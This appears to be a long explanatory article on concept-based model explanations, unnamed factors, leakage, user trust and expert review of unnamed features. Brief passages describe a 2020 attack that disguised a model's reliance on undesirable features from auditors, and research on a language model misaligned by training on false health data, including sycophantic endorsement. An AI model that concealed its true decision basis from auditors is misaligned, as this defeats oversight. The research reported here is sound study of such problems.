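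*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping entries in this way will eventually produce unnatural states for almost any shape of the region that natural states occupy. It also reports shifts away from natural states with three common methods, including replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate normally dormant pathways, which may change the output just as the researchers predicted. The explanation would then pass the agreement test and still be wrong about how the model normally works.

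Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural states when training one kind of intervention on a language model with 7 billion parameters. This moved the states closer to natural ones, and the intervention remained just as accurate. Kumar and Ahuja prefer to avoid deletion tests. They cite a 2020 attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features. An auditor who tested the model only with unnatural inputs would have missed how it behaved on real ones.

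Besides the replacement value, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on the inputs used for comparison and on whether researchers measure probabilities, logits or accuracy, and that papers often don't state these choices. If a finding holds with zero, average and resampled values, it is less likely to be caused by one unnatural replacement. If it doesn't hold with all three, researchers should report every result.

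### Which figures to report together

A report on a mixed explanation should include at least three figures:

- coverage, with and without the unnamed factors
- the share of answers that change when researchers replace the unnamed parts, along with the replacement they used
- the error in predicted effects, for interventions of the size that users will make

The share of changed answers equals 1 − SIS when the replacement covers everything unnamed. The report should give this share separately for each answer, because of cases like the rare disease. None of the three figures measures whether the concepts' names are accurate, so the report also needs a measure of leakage and a check of the concepts against true labels. Completeness is worth adding when developers are deciding whether to extend the concept list, and SURF is worth adding when users will see only a short list of concepts and their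 importances.

Reports of average coverage should also give the share of answers that change when the unnamed factors are set to zero, because very different models can have the same average. Suppose two models each answer yes to 1,000 applications, and named concepts supply an average of 90% of the contributions in both. In the first model, they supply 90% in every decision and all the contributions point towards yes, so setting the unnamed factors to zero changes no answers. In the second, named concepts supply all the contributions in 900 decisions and none in the other 100. Setting the unnamed factors to zero leaves those 100 applications with a logit of zero, so the answer changes to no for 10% of applicants.

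The size of the change also matters because an answer close to the threshold flips easily. Subtracting 0.8 from the logit reverses the decision in case B, which started at 0.4, but would not reverse one that started at 4.0. Listing each flipped decision's logits before and after would show whether the unnamed factors mostly decide close cases or also decide clear ones.

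## How unnamed factors affect trust

A doctor may trust a model because the named concepts in its explanations make medical sense, but whether that trust is warranted also depends on the unnamed factors. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes trust from warranted trust. People trust a model if they expect it to keep to a "contract", such as grading knees from signs of disease, and accept some risk that it won't. Their trust is warranted if it comes from the model's ability to keep the contract, so that making the model better or worse at this could change how much they trust it.

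*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be at the right level without being warranted. For example, someone who trusts an excellent model only because they like its logo would trust it just as much if the model got worse.

Suppose the explanation shown to a doctor hides an unnamed factor that tracks early bone damage. If a later version of the model relied on scanner marks instead, the doctor might see the same explanation. The doctor would then not know to adjust their trust in the hidden factor, at least until wrong grades came to light.

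### Can a small share decide the answer?

Someone could defend relying on the named part like this:

- On average, the unnamed share of the output is small.
- A small share cannot decide an answer.
- So people can rely on the named part.

Whether Case B is a counterexample to the second premise depends on how we measure the unnamed factor's share. If we treat the named concepts as one block worth −0.4, the unnamed factor makes up 61% of the contributions, which is not small. But the −0.4 could be the sum of some concepts worth +9.8 and others worth −10.2. If we count these two groups separately, the unnamed factor's share is only 5%, and it still changes the answer from no to yes.

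A defender could make the second premise true by always adding up the named concepts and the unnamed factors separately. In a yes-or-no model with a threshold of zero, the unnamed total can then reverse the named total only if it is larger, so its share must exceed half. That share is 40% in case A and 67% in case B. But the first premise then no longer supports the conclusion, because it gives an average share, while the second premise is about the share in a particular decision. If the average is 10%, the share could still be half or more in up to one decision in five.

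The reply also fails when a model chooses between several answers. Suppose a language model is choosing the next word:

| Contribution to the logit | "buy" | "sell" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Unnamed factors | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.6 |

The unnamed factors supply only 10% of the logit for "buy", but the named concepts alone would have produced "sell". Even a small contribution from unnamed factors can change the answer when the named concepts give the options similar logits.

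Averages are least informative about rare inputs. Suppose the unnamed share is 10% for 9,995 test patients and 100% for five with an unusual condition. The average is 10.045%, so a reader would not suspect that the model handles those five patients differently. Inputs unlike any in the test set don't affect the average at all.

### When experts' corrections stop helping

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that correcting a model's concepts can stop helping when information bypasses the named concepts. A doctor who corrects the concepts for a noisy but readable X-ray might therefore expect a better answer and not get one. They trained models on ordinary photographs, then tested them on images with random noise added. When the noise affected 5% of the pixels, the accuracy of a concept embedding model with a shortened list of bird concepts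 fell from 74% to 24%.

In a strict bottleneck, correcting every concept removes the effect of image noise, because the second stage then receives the same values from a noisy image as from a clean one. In a concept embedding model, a correction only selects the vector for "present" or "absent", and the model has computed both vectors from the noisy image. These vectors may be unlike any that the second stage received in training, a problem called leakage poisoning. Even with every concept corrected, the concept embedding model was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones.

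Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier that uses only the corrected concepts. On noisy images, the existing models with a bypass often fell below an approximation of this minimum standard. In those cases, an expert would have done better to ignore the model and work from the corrected concepts.

Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept's vector into a constant part and an adjustment that depends on the image:

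c = c̄ + (1 − H(p̂)) · r(x)

Here c̄ is the constant vector, r(x) is the adjustment and p̂ is the model's estimated probability that the concept is present. H(p̂) measures the model's uncertainty, which is 0 when p̂ is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 when p̂ is 0.5. The model uses 92% of the adjustment when p̂ is 0.99, but only 3% when p̂ is 0.6. This helps with noisy images, where the models were less certain about concepts. Training also drops adjustments at random and penalises wrong answers that the model gives using the constant vectors and true concepts alone, so the model learns to work without the adjustments.

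On clean animal photographs with a shortened concept list, MixCEM was slightly less accurate than the concept embedding model (88.7% against 90.1%). On noisy ones, after corrections, it was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate than the concept embedding model and up to about 41 points more accurate than a variant trained specifically to respond to corrections. Its advantage was much smaller when nobody corrected the concepts, with 30% accuracy against the concept embedding model's 24% on the bird photographs with 5% noise.

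MixCEM depends on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar images. If the model confidently misreads an image, most of the adjustment still applies. The researchers add that an expert cannot correct a concept if the image is too poor to judge it, and that corrections did not always restore the accuracy seen on clean images.

In a later defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga lists this failure among the safety concerns that others have raised, and accepts those concerns as legitimate without trying to rebut them. Marcou and colleagues' method, in which corrections also update the unnamed variables, may be vulnerable too. It computes the relationships between concepts and unnamed variables from each image, so noise could distort the update.

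### A warning for each decision

The small-share argument would be stronger if the model reported the unnamed share for each decision instead of an average, and gave a warning whenever removing the unnamed part would change the answer. Case B would trigger the warning, but case A would not. Rare conditions would trigger it as reliably as common ones. In a model that adds up contributions, the check takes one subtraction.

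This repairs much of the argument, but the absence of a warning doesn't prove that the named part is sound. Leakage would not trigger a warning, and the result depends on what value replaces the unnamed part, such as zero or an average. A concept embedding model has no separate unnamed contribution to remove, although MixCEM's answer could be compared with one based only on the constant vectors.

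An answer that comes with a warning can still be right. With nine animal concepts, the strict bottleneck tested by Marcou and colleagues was right 68% of the time, and the model with unnamed variables was right 92% of the time. If a model was right 92% of the time but its named part alone was right only 68% of the time, the unnamed part would have to correct at least 24 answers in every 100. Each correction would trigger a warning, so a user who rejected every answer with a warning would reject at least 24 correct answers.

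### What people do with incomplete explanations

Explanations can help people a great deal when the decisive factor has a name. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 people had to work out which of two image classifiers relied on the object in the picture and which relied on a written caption. Only 52% got it right when they saw maps of the important pixels, about the same as guessing, but they were almost always right when they saw scores for the concepts.

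*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) studied what happens when explanations leave things out. It calls an explanation sound if what it states about the system is true, and complete if it covers the whole system. A mixed explanation that shows only its named part is at best sound but incomplete. Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to songs chosen by a music recommender and read explanations of the choices. The researchers divided them into four groups and gave each group explanations that differed in soundness and completeness from those of the other groups.

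People who received explanations that were both sound and complete had three of the four highest scores for understanding the recommender, and most of them trusted the explanations highly. People who received sound but incomplete explanations understood the recommender poorly, yet trusted the explanations more than people who received complete but oversimplified ones did. Participants also had trouble telling inaccuracy from omission. Their ratings of the explanations' accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale.

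Every participant in Kulesza and colleagues' study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a full list of its inputs. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) calls a similar problem "over-interpreting unspecified information". Readers of a mixed explanation might likewise guess what an unnamed factor means. However, each group in Kulesza and colleagues' study had only four or five people, and the omitted details could all have been put into words.

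*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that leaving out a decisive factor can create unwarranted trust. The researchers asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, and objected most to race and gender. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students most wanted. Forty-one of the students then saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

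| What the students saw | Match with the classifier's predictions | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and both wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The classifier was the same in every row. All three explanations predicted its answers almost perfectly, because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. The researchers had also told the students that the explanations showed only correlations. Each group had about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. Another six students could explore different explanations interactively, and only one trusted the classifier.

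The study shows that hiding a decisive factor can raise trust, but not that showing the size of an unnamed factor would lower it. The students objected to race and gender because they recognised them, and they might not have objected to "Factor 218, +1.1" even if it stood for race.

### Recent studies of concept explanations

People can rely too much on a model even when they see its concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a study of experts in which participants who did not correct concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time, so they must have accepted wrong answers in at least 11% of cases. Participants who made corrections agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time and were more accurate. In a separate study of laypeople, corrections increased agreement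 with the model but improved accuracy only for those using a less accurate model.

Visible mistakes in the concepts don't always make people more cautious. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined this with bird photographs whose species the model had identified correctly. In one condition, the number of mistaken concepts had almost no effect on whether participants also got the species right (odds ratio 1.12, where 1 means no effect). The analysis was exploratory, and the study's questionnaire did not measure trust in the concepts separately from trust in the final answer. A study of mixed explanations would need to measure both, because someone can reasonably trust the named concepts but doubt the answer.

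Studies of other kinds of explanation suggest that people who are new to AI or unsure of their own ability are most at risk of trusting wrong answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people could switch from their own answer to the AI's. With a written explanation, those with no experience of AI switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the explanations barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. People with experience switched 51.1% and 36.9% of the time. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that short explanations were most likely to mislead people who were unsure whether they could solve the problem themselves.

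People may rely less on an explanation when they know that information is missing. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations showing a range of input values that would change the model's answer. People relied on the model more with these explanations than with no explanation, but the effect disappeared when the researchers hid important inputs. The participants may have become more cautious, or they may have been unable to use the explanation.

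No published study appears to have directly compared showing an "other factors" term with hiding it. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) has the closest design, comparing explanations that show uncertainty about each input's contribution with explanations that hide it. But being uncertain about a factor's contribution is different from being unable to name the factor, since an unnamed factor's contribution can be known exactly.

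### Three ways to display the unnamed part

Until someone runs such a study, developers have to choose a display by reasoning from this indirect evidence. For case B, with the classifier looking for arthritis, the main options are:

| Display | What a doctor would see | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the unnamed part | Named concepts −0.4, answer yes | Short, and entirely in medical terms | The doctor cannot tell what decided the answer |
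| Show its size | Also "unnamed factor +1.1, leftover −0.3; without them, the answer would be no" | Identifies decisions that need a second look | A real sign of disease and a scanner mark look the same |
| Show its size with examples | Also X-rays on which the unnamed factor is highest and lowest | May suggest what the factor tracks | The doctor may see a pattern that the model doesn't use |

Hiding the unnamed part is the hardest option to defend. An attentive doctor might notice that −0.4 does not fit a yes, but not if the display listed only the concepts in favour of the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful, since experts sometimes explain only part of their own reasoning. That is a good reason to show the named part, but not to hide that something is missing.

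Showing the size of the unnamed share can help readers decide how much to trust an explanation, since people can make some use of numbers. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants placed more trust in the system whose percentages showed it as more reliable. However, a reliability percentage is easier to interpret than an unnamed share. "90% explained" could reassure a doctor even when the unnamed 10% reversed the decision, so the display should also show what the answer would have been without the unnamed part.

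Examples would help most if a doctor could recognise what the X-rays have in common and then check it. They work less well for the leftover term. Developers could show the X-rays where its total effect is largest, but different information might produce that effect in each one.

Researchers could randomly assign doctors to the displays and measure how often they follow the model's right and wrong answers. They would test two versions of the model, one in which the unnamed factor tracks early bone damage and one in which it tracks scanner marks. If a display supports warranted trust, doctors should rely less on the version that tracks scanner marks. A display that shows only the size of the factor's contribution would probably fail this test whenever that size was the same in both versions. A display that shows examples might pass if the scanner marks were visible in them.

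## How experts can review a factor that has no name

A doctor who compares X-rays with high and low values of an unnamed factor may guess what it tracks. Before anyone acts on that guess, experts need to establish what makes the factor rise or fall, how it affects the output, and whether it should influence the decision.

A factor's effect on a model's output can differ from what the inputs that activate it suggest. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder feature found in language models at OpenAI. The passages that activated it most were long, emotional political arguments. When the researchers strengthened it, the model's answers became aggressive and often used violent rhetoric. Someone who had seen only the passages might have expected the feature to make the model talk about politics.

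### Objecting to a factor without naming it

Experts can sometimes decide that a factor should not count without knowing what it is. Suppose a hospital X-rays the same knee on two machines, and the unnamed factor from case B contributes +1.1 for one image and +0.2 for the other. The knee is the same, so most of the difference must come from how the machines produce their images. A radiologist can object to that without knowing which image property is responsible.

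In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Darker skin around a mole tended to push the classifiers towards "malignant". The researchers could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting and camera settings. Both possibilities worried them, so they could object to the factor before knowing which it was.

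Approving an unnamed factor takes more evidence than rejecting one. A single unwanted influence is a reason to object, but a factor that passes the two-machine test might still respond to a patient's age or to the labels one clinic puts on its films. Experts could reasonably approve a factor if it keeps predicting disease at new hospitals and their tests find no unwanted influence. This evidence would not be enough where people are entitled to reasons for a decision, as rejected loan applicants are in the United States.

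### Which factors to review first

Steerling-8B has more than 100,000 unnamed concepts, so experts can examine only a small share of them. It makes sense to start with those that affect the output most. Developers could switch off each factor and rerun the model, but that takes a separate run for every factor and every example. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who typically work with a dictionary of about two million features, estimate the effects with a formula instead:

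δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's state at one word of the prompt, ā is its average state over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a particular reply, and g is the gradient of that loss. The result, δ, estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature's score changed to its average. Suppose the score is 3, the average is 1, and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit the score rises. Then δ = 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4, so this change would make the reply about a third less likely.

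The researchers tried this on a model that misbehaved on many topics after training on false health information. They collected 35 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable replies to the same prompts, and ranked features by the difference in δ between the two replies. They then strengthened or suppressed each of the top 100 features while a model was writing, and GPT-5 graded the results. This list contained more features that changed the model's behaviour than a list based on how much each feature's activity differed between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

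The feature for aggressive text ranked first, as it did in a separate experiment with a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Strengthening the feature in well-behaved models increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%.

Testing the top features directly was important because predictions based on gradients can be wrong for large changes. A ranking by average effect can miss a factor that decides only a few answers, so reviewers of a model that makes decisions should also count how many answers change when they remove each factor. If a factor comes from a sparse autoencoder, they should check that it reappears when developers retrain the autoencoder.

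### Strong, weak and absent

Experts can misread a factor if they see only the examples on which it is strongest. If a factor responds to any pale band in an X-ray, and the ten strongest examples happen to show severe arthritis, experts will probably describe the factor as arthritis. They also need examples where the factor is weak and where it is absent. Picking these at random from each range of values prevents anyone from selecting the ones that suit a favourite theory.

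Strong and weak examples may also differ in ways unrelated to the factor. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this. To test methods that explain melanoma classifiers, the researchers trained control classifiers to detect one known property of a mole and checked whether each method could find it. One control was meant to detect a blue-white veil and was trained on images from groups with high and low veil scores. Hardly any images showed a veil, so the groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in their veil scores but by 1.22 in their scores for visible blood vessels. When the researchers varied each property in generated images, the change in vessels raised the control's logit by 4.9 and the change in the veil by only 1.2. The control had probably learned to detect vessels.

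For each of four other properties, the team then paired images that differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in that property and by at most 0.158 in any other. Reviewers of an unnamed factor need pairs like these, which differ in the factor but have similar values for all the named concepts. Otherwise they may describe a named concept that tends to accompany the factor.

### Changing the factor

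Even well-matched examples show only what correlates with a factor. To find out how the factor affects the model's output, developers have to change it, for instance by setting it to a neutral value and rerunning the model. With images, they can also show experts what changing the factor looks like.

DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to make two versions of each photograph, one that a given classifier would classify as benign and one that it would classify as malignant, and to change only what affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists compared the versions for 192 original images and all five classifiers, without knowing which version was which. For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, which the dermatologists could still add to.

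For every classifier, the difference the dermatologists noted most often was darker pigmentation of the mole, which they also look for themselves. They also frequently noted pinker skin around the mole, in 42% of one classifier's pairs of close-up images. To check this, the researchers changed the tint of 20,260 images with ordinary colour-editing software. Making the images pinker shifted one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), a university article about the study, DeGrave attributes the pinkness to lighting or colour balance and says it should not influence clinical decisions.

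This method examines a classifier's whole output. To examine one unnamed factor, developers could instead train the generator to raise and lower that factor's value.

Generated images can introduce errors. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a change in such an image may reflect what the generator has learned about realistic images, or a flaw in the procedure, and tell us little about the classifier. When Rahman and colleagues increased pigmentation in their generator, a separate program that detects these properties measured a rise of 3.2 standard deviations in pigmentation but 7.2 in blue-white veil. An expert who saw the classifier react could easily have attributed the whole reaction to pigmentation. Editing the tint directly avoids much of this problem, but few medical properties are as easy to edit as colour.

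Despite these flaws, changing the images identified the right property for all 16 controls that Rahman and colleagues trained on matched pairs for their audit. A common alternative, which measures how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction in the model's state, identified the right property for 11 of them.

### Independent descriptions

Experts should write down what they see before they discuss it, as the two dermatologists did. Otherwise the group may settle on the first plausible suggestion. Discussion is more useful afterwards, especially between people with different training.

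In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues studied classifiers for eight tasks, using photographs of the eye's exterior, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. Their image generator had many unnamed, adjustable settings. They found the settings that most changed each classifier's prediction and showed a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists what each one did to the images. The clinicians suggested what a setting represented, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier.

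Some settings matched familiar signs, such as the spokes of a cataract. Another added eyeliner, which made a classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex. A third setting made the edge of the eyelid paler, which raised the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel thought this might reflect a gland disease that is more common in people with diabetes, but advised against using it alone for screening.

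The panel could not explain every setting. One setting raised the collarbones in chest X-rays, which lowered the predicted chance that the patient was Black. The panel's knowledge of bedside X-ray machines and of curvature of the spine suggested the opposite effect. The panel suggested that the dataset might have an unusual mix of patients and called for further investigation. With some other settings, the experts could see the image change but could not clearly describe or explain how. It is therefore normal for an expert to be unable to describe a change, and a review needs a way to record this.

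### Testing descriptions against decoys

Experts who look for a pattern may find one in noise and supply a medical story for it. The same mistake can occur in computer analysis. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which had no real connection to the images. Their audit still found statistically significant responses to some properties and ranked some of them as if they had been the classifier's target. The shuffled classifiers differed from the genuine controls in the size of their responses. Relative to the normal variation in each classifier's output, real melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation setting about four times as strongly as the shuffled ones.

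Reviewers should compare a result with what noise produces. Yeh and colleagues describe this practice for concept directions, where a concept's score counts only if it differs significantly from scores for concepts built from random examples. To test human descriptions in a similar way, reviewers can mix in sets of X-rays sorted into "high" and "low" at random, without telling the experts which sets are real. If an expert describes a pattern in half of the random sets, that expert's confident description of a real factor means little.

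Reviewers should then test each description on new cases. Suppose a second expert, who has read only the description, sees 20 new pairs of X-rays and picks the one in each pair with the higher value of the factor. Guessing would give ten correct choices on average, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. But if reviewers test ten worthless descriptions, the chance that at least one scores 15 or more is about 19%. When they test many descriptions, they should either require a higher score or repeat the test with new cases.

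Scoring better than chance is not enough, because a vague description such as "looks diseased" may fit the high examples of many factors. The same expert should therefore repeat the test with decoy descriptions, which are plausible but were written for other factors. If the expert gets 16 pairs right with the real description and 15 with a decoy, the test has shown very little about what this factor tracks.

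### Accept, restrict, remove or leave open

After these tests, experts can accept the factor, restrict it, remove it or leave the question open. They might restrict a factor by not letting it change an answer on its own, or by using it only for images from machines they have tested. If they leave the question open, users should continue to see a warning whenever the factor changes the answer.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) showed how well removing features can work. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. They identified 67 sparse autoencoder features that contributed to its answers, and looked at the passages that activated each feature and the words it promoted. They judged 55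 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and switched them off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After people chose 55 features to remove | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
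| After the same removal and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing the 55 features that most helped predict gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Human judgement did as well overall as an automatic choice that used gender labels, and better for the worst group, the one of the four with the lowest accuracy. The further training used only the original, unbalanced data, yet the result came close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

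The people who judged the features only had to recognise that a feature had nothing to do with being a professor or a nurse, and didn't need an exact name for it. But the factors had to make some sense. When the judges tried the same thing with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

A hospital is unlikely to get results this good, because the researchers judged the features themselves and had built the task around gender, so they knew what kind of problem to look for. The language model was also tiny, with 70 million weights. Reviewers of an arthritis classifier might not know which unwanted influences to suspect, and a feature that looks irrelevant could be an unfamiliar sign of disease.

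### Learning to use a factor before describing it

People may be able to recognise and use a factor that they cannot yet put into words. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero's chess concepts and four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

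| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. One grandmaster called an idea behind one of the concepts useful but "not natural".

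Before involving people, the researchers checked that another AI system could learn each concept. A weaker version of AlphaZero improved much more after studying positions that illustrated a concept than after studying random positions. The human study had no comparison with unrelated positions. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned partly to expect strange moves from AlphaZero, although top players already look for unusual ideas. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help to distinguish this effect from learning the concepts.

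Radiologists could take a similar test. They would study X-rays labeled with an unnamed factor's values, then estimate its value on new ones. If they did well without being able to say how, the factor would at least be something people can see. The test would not show whether the factor should be used in diagnosis. Winning games has shown that AlphaZero's ideas work, but evidence for a medical factor has to come from patient outcomes.

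### New words and automatic labels

Once several people can recognise a factor, they need a name for it. Hewitt and colleagues recommend a new word, because a familiar one encourages people to see what they expect. They would call OpenAI's sentiment neuron "sentiment_M", with M for "machine".

They also taught new words to a language model. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word. Users could then include the word in prompts. Two of the words conveyed human ideas to the model, one about the length of a reply and one about the variety of replies. A third, "good_M", stood for the model's own notion of a good reply, so people could ask for a "good_M" answer and see what the model produced. A word like this for an unnamed factor could give reviewers another source of examples, although they would still need to test their interpretation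 on other cases.

Hewitt and colleagues defend new words against the objection that AI concepts will converge with human ones as models improve. They argue that a model with superhuman abilities must know things that people don't, so the gap is likely to widen. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers some support, based on a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The factors closest to the network's final choice may therefore be among the hardest to name, though the deeper layers might hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

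Hewitt and colleagues also respond to the objection that a complete map of a model's features would make new words unnecessary. They point out that neuroscientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but the map alone has not given them a meaningful understanding of the animal.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can have a word for something without understanding it. Reviewers can test whether a new word has a shared meaning by teaching it to several experts with the same examples, then asking each to apply it to new cases. If the experts disagree, the word identifies the factor without describing it.

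When there are too many factors for people to examine, language models can write the labels, but each label depends on what the model was given. GPT-5 described OpenAI's aggressive-text feature differently when given the passages that activated the feature than when given the text that the feature produced. Guide Labs' labels for Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts describe only the concepts' effects. A useful label should state both what activates the factor and what the factor does, and reviewers should test the two parts separately.

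Researchers often test a label's description of what activates a factor by giving the label to a second language model and asking it to predict which new passages will activate the factor. This test needs decoys too, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that many features of a network with random weights also got high scores for their descriptions. Reviewers can test the label's description of the factor's effects by using it to predict what will happen when they strengthen or suppress the factor. Asking people which name they prefer, as Guide Labs did for Atlas, doesn't replace either test.

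### A review record for case B

An invented record shows how a review of the unnamed factor in case B might turn out. The reviewers call the factor K7 because that label doesn't suggest a meaning.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect | K7 contributes +1.1 in case B. Without it, the logit falls from 0.4 to −0.7 and the answer changes to no. Removing it changes 60 of 1,000 test answers. |
| Examples | 12 pairs of X-rays with high and low values of K7 and similar named concepts |
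| Independent descriptions | Radiologist 1: "denser bone under the cartilage". Radiologist 2: "a pale band across the image". Radiologist 3: no consistent difference. |
| Randomly sorted sets | None of the radiologists described a pattern. |
| New cases | "Denser bone" picked the higher value in 15 of 20 pairs, "pale band" in 17, and a decoy, "narrower joint space", in 11. |
| Direct change | After software removed the band from the X-ray in case B, K7's contribution fell to +0.5 and the other contributions stayed the same. The logit was −0.2, so the answer was no. |
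| Removal at other hospitals | Accuracy fell from 86% to 84%. |
| Decision | Restrict. K7 may not change an answer on its own, and a radiologist will review case B. |
| Name | None accepted |

Both descriptions did well on new cases, perhaps because K7 responds to both the band and denser bone, or because the two often appear together. Editing the image showed that the band accounted for 0.6 of the 1.1, enough to change the answer from no to yes. A mark left by a scanner should not decide whether someone has arthritis, so the reviewers could restrict K7 without knowing where the other 0.5 came from.

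They had a reason not to remove it altogether, since the classifier was slightly less accurate without it at hospitals whose scanners don't leave the band. The rest of K7 may reflect a real change in the bone. To find out, the developers could try to split K7 into two factors, and the hospitals could X-ray the same knees on both kinds of scanner. If one new factor stayed the same across scanners and rose with bone density, the radiologists could test "denser bone" as its name again.
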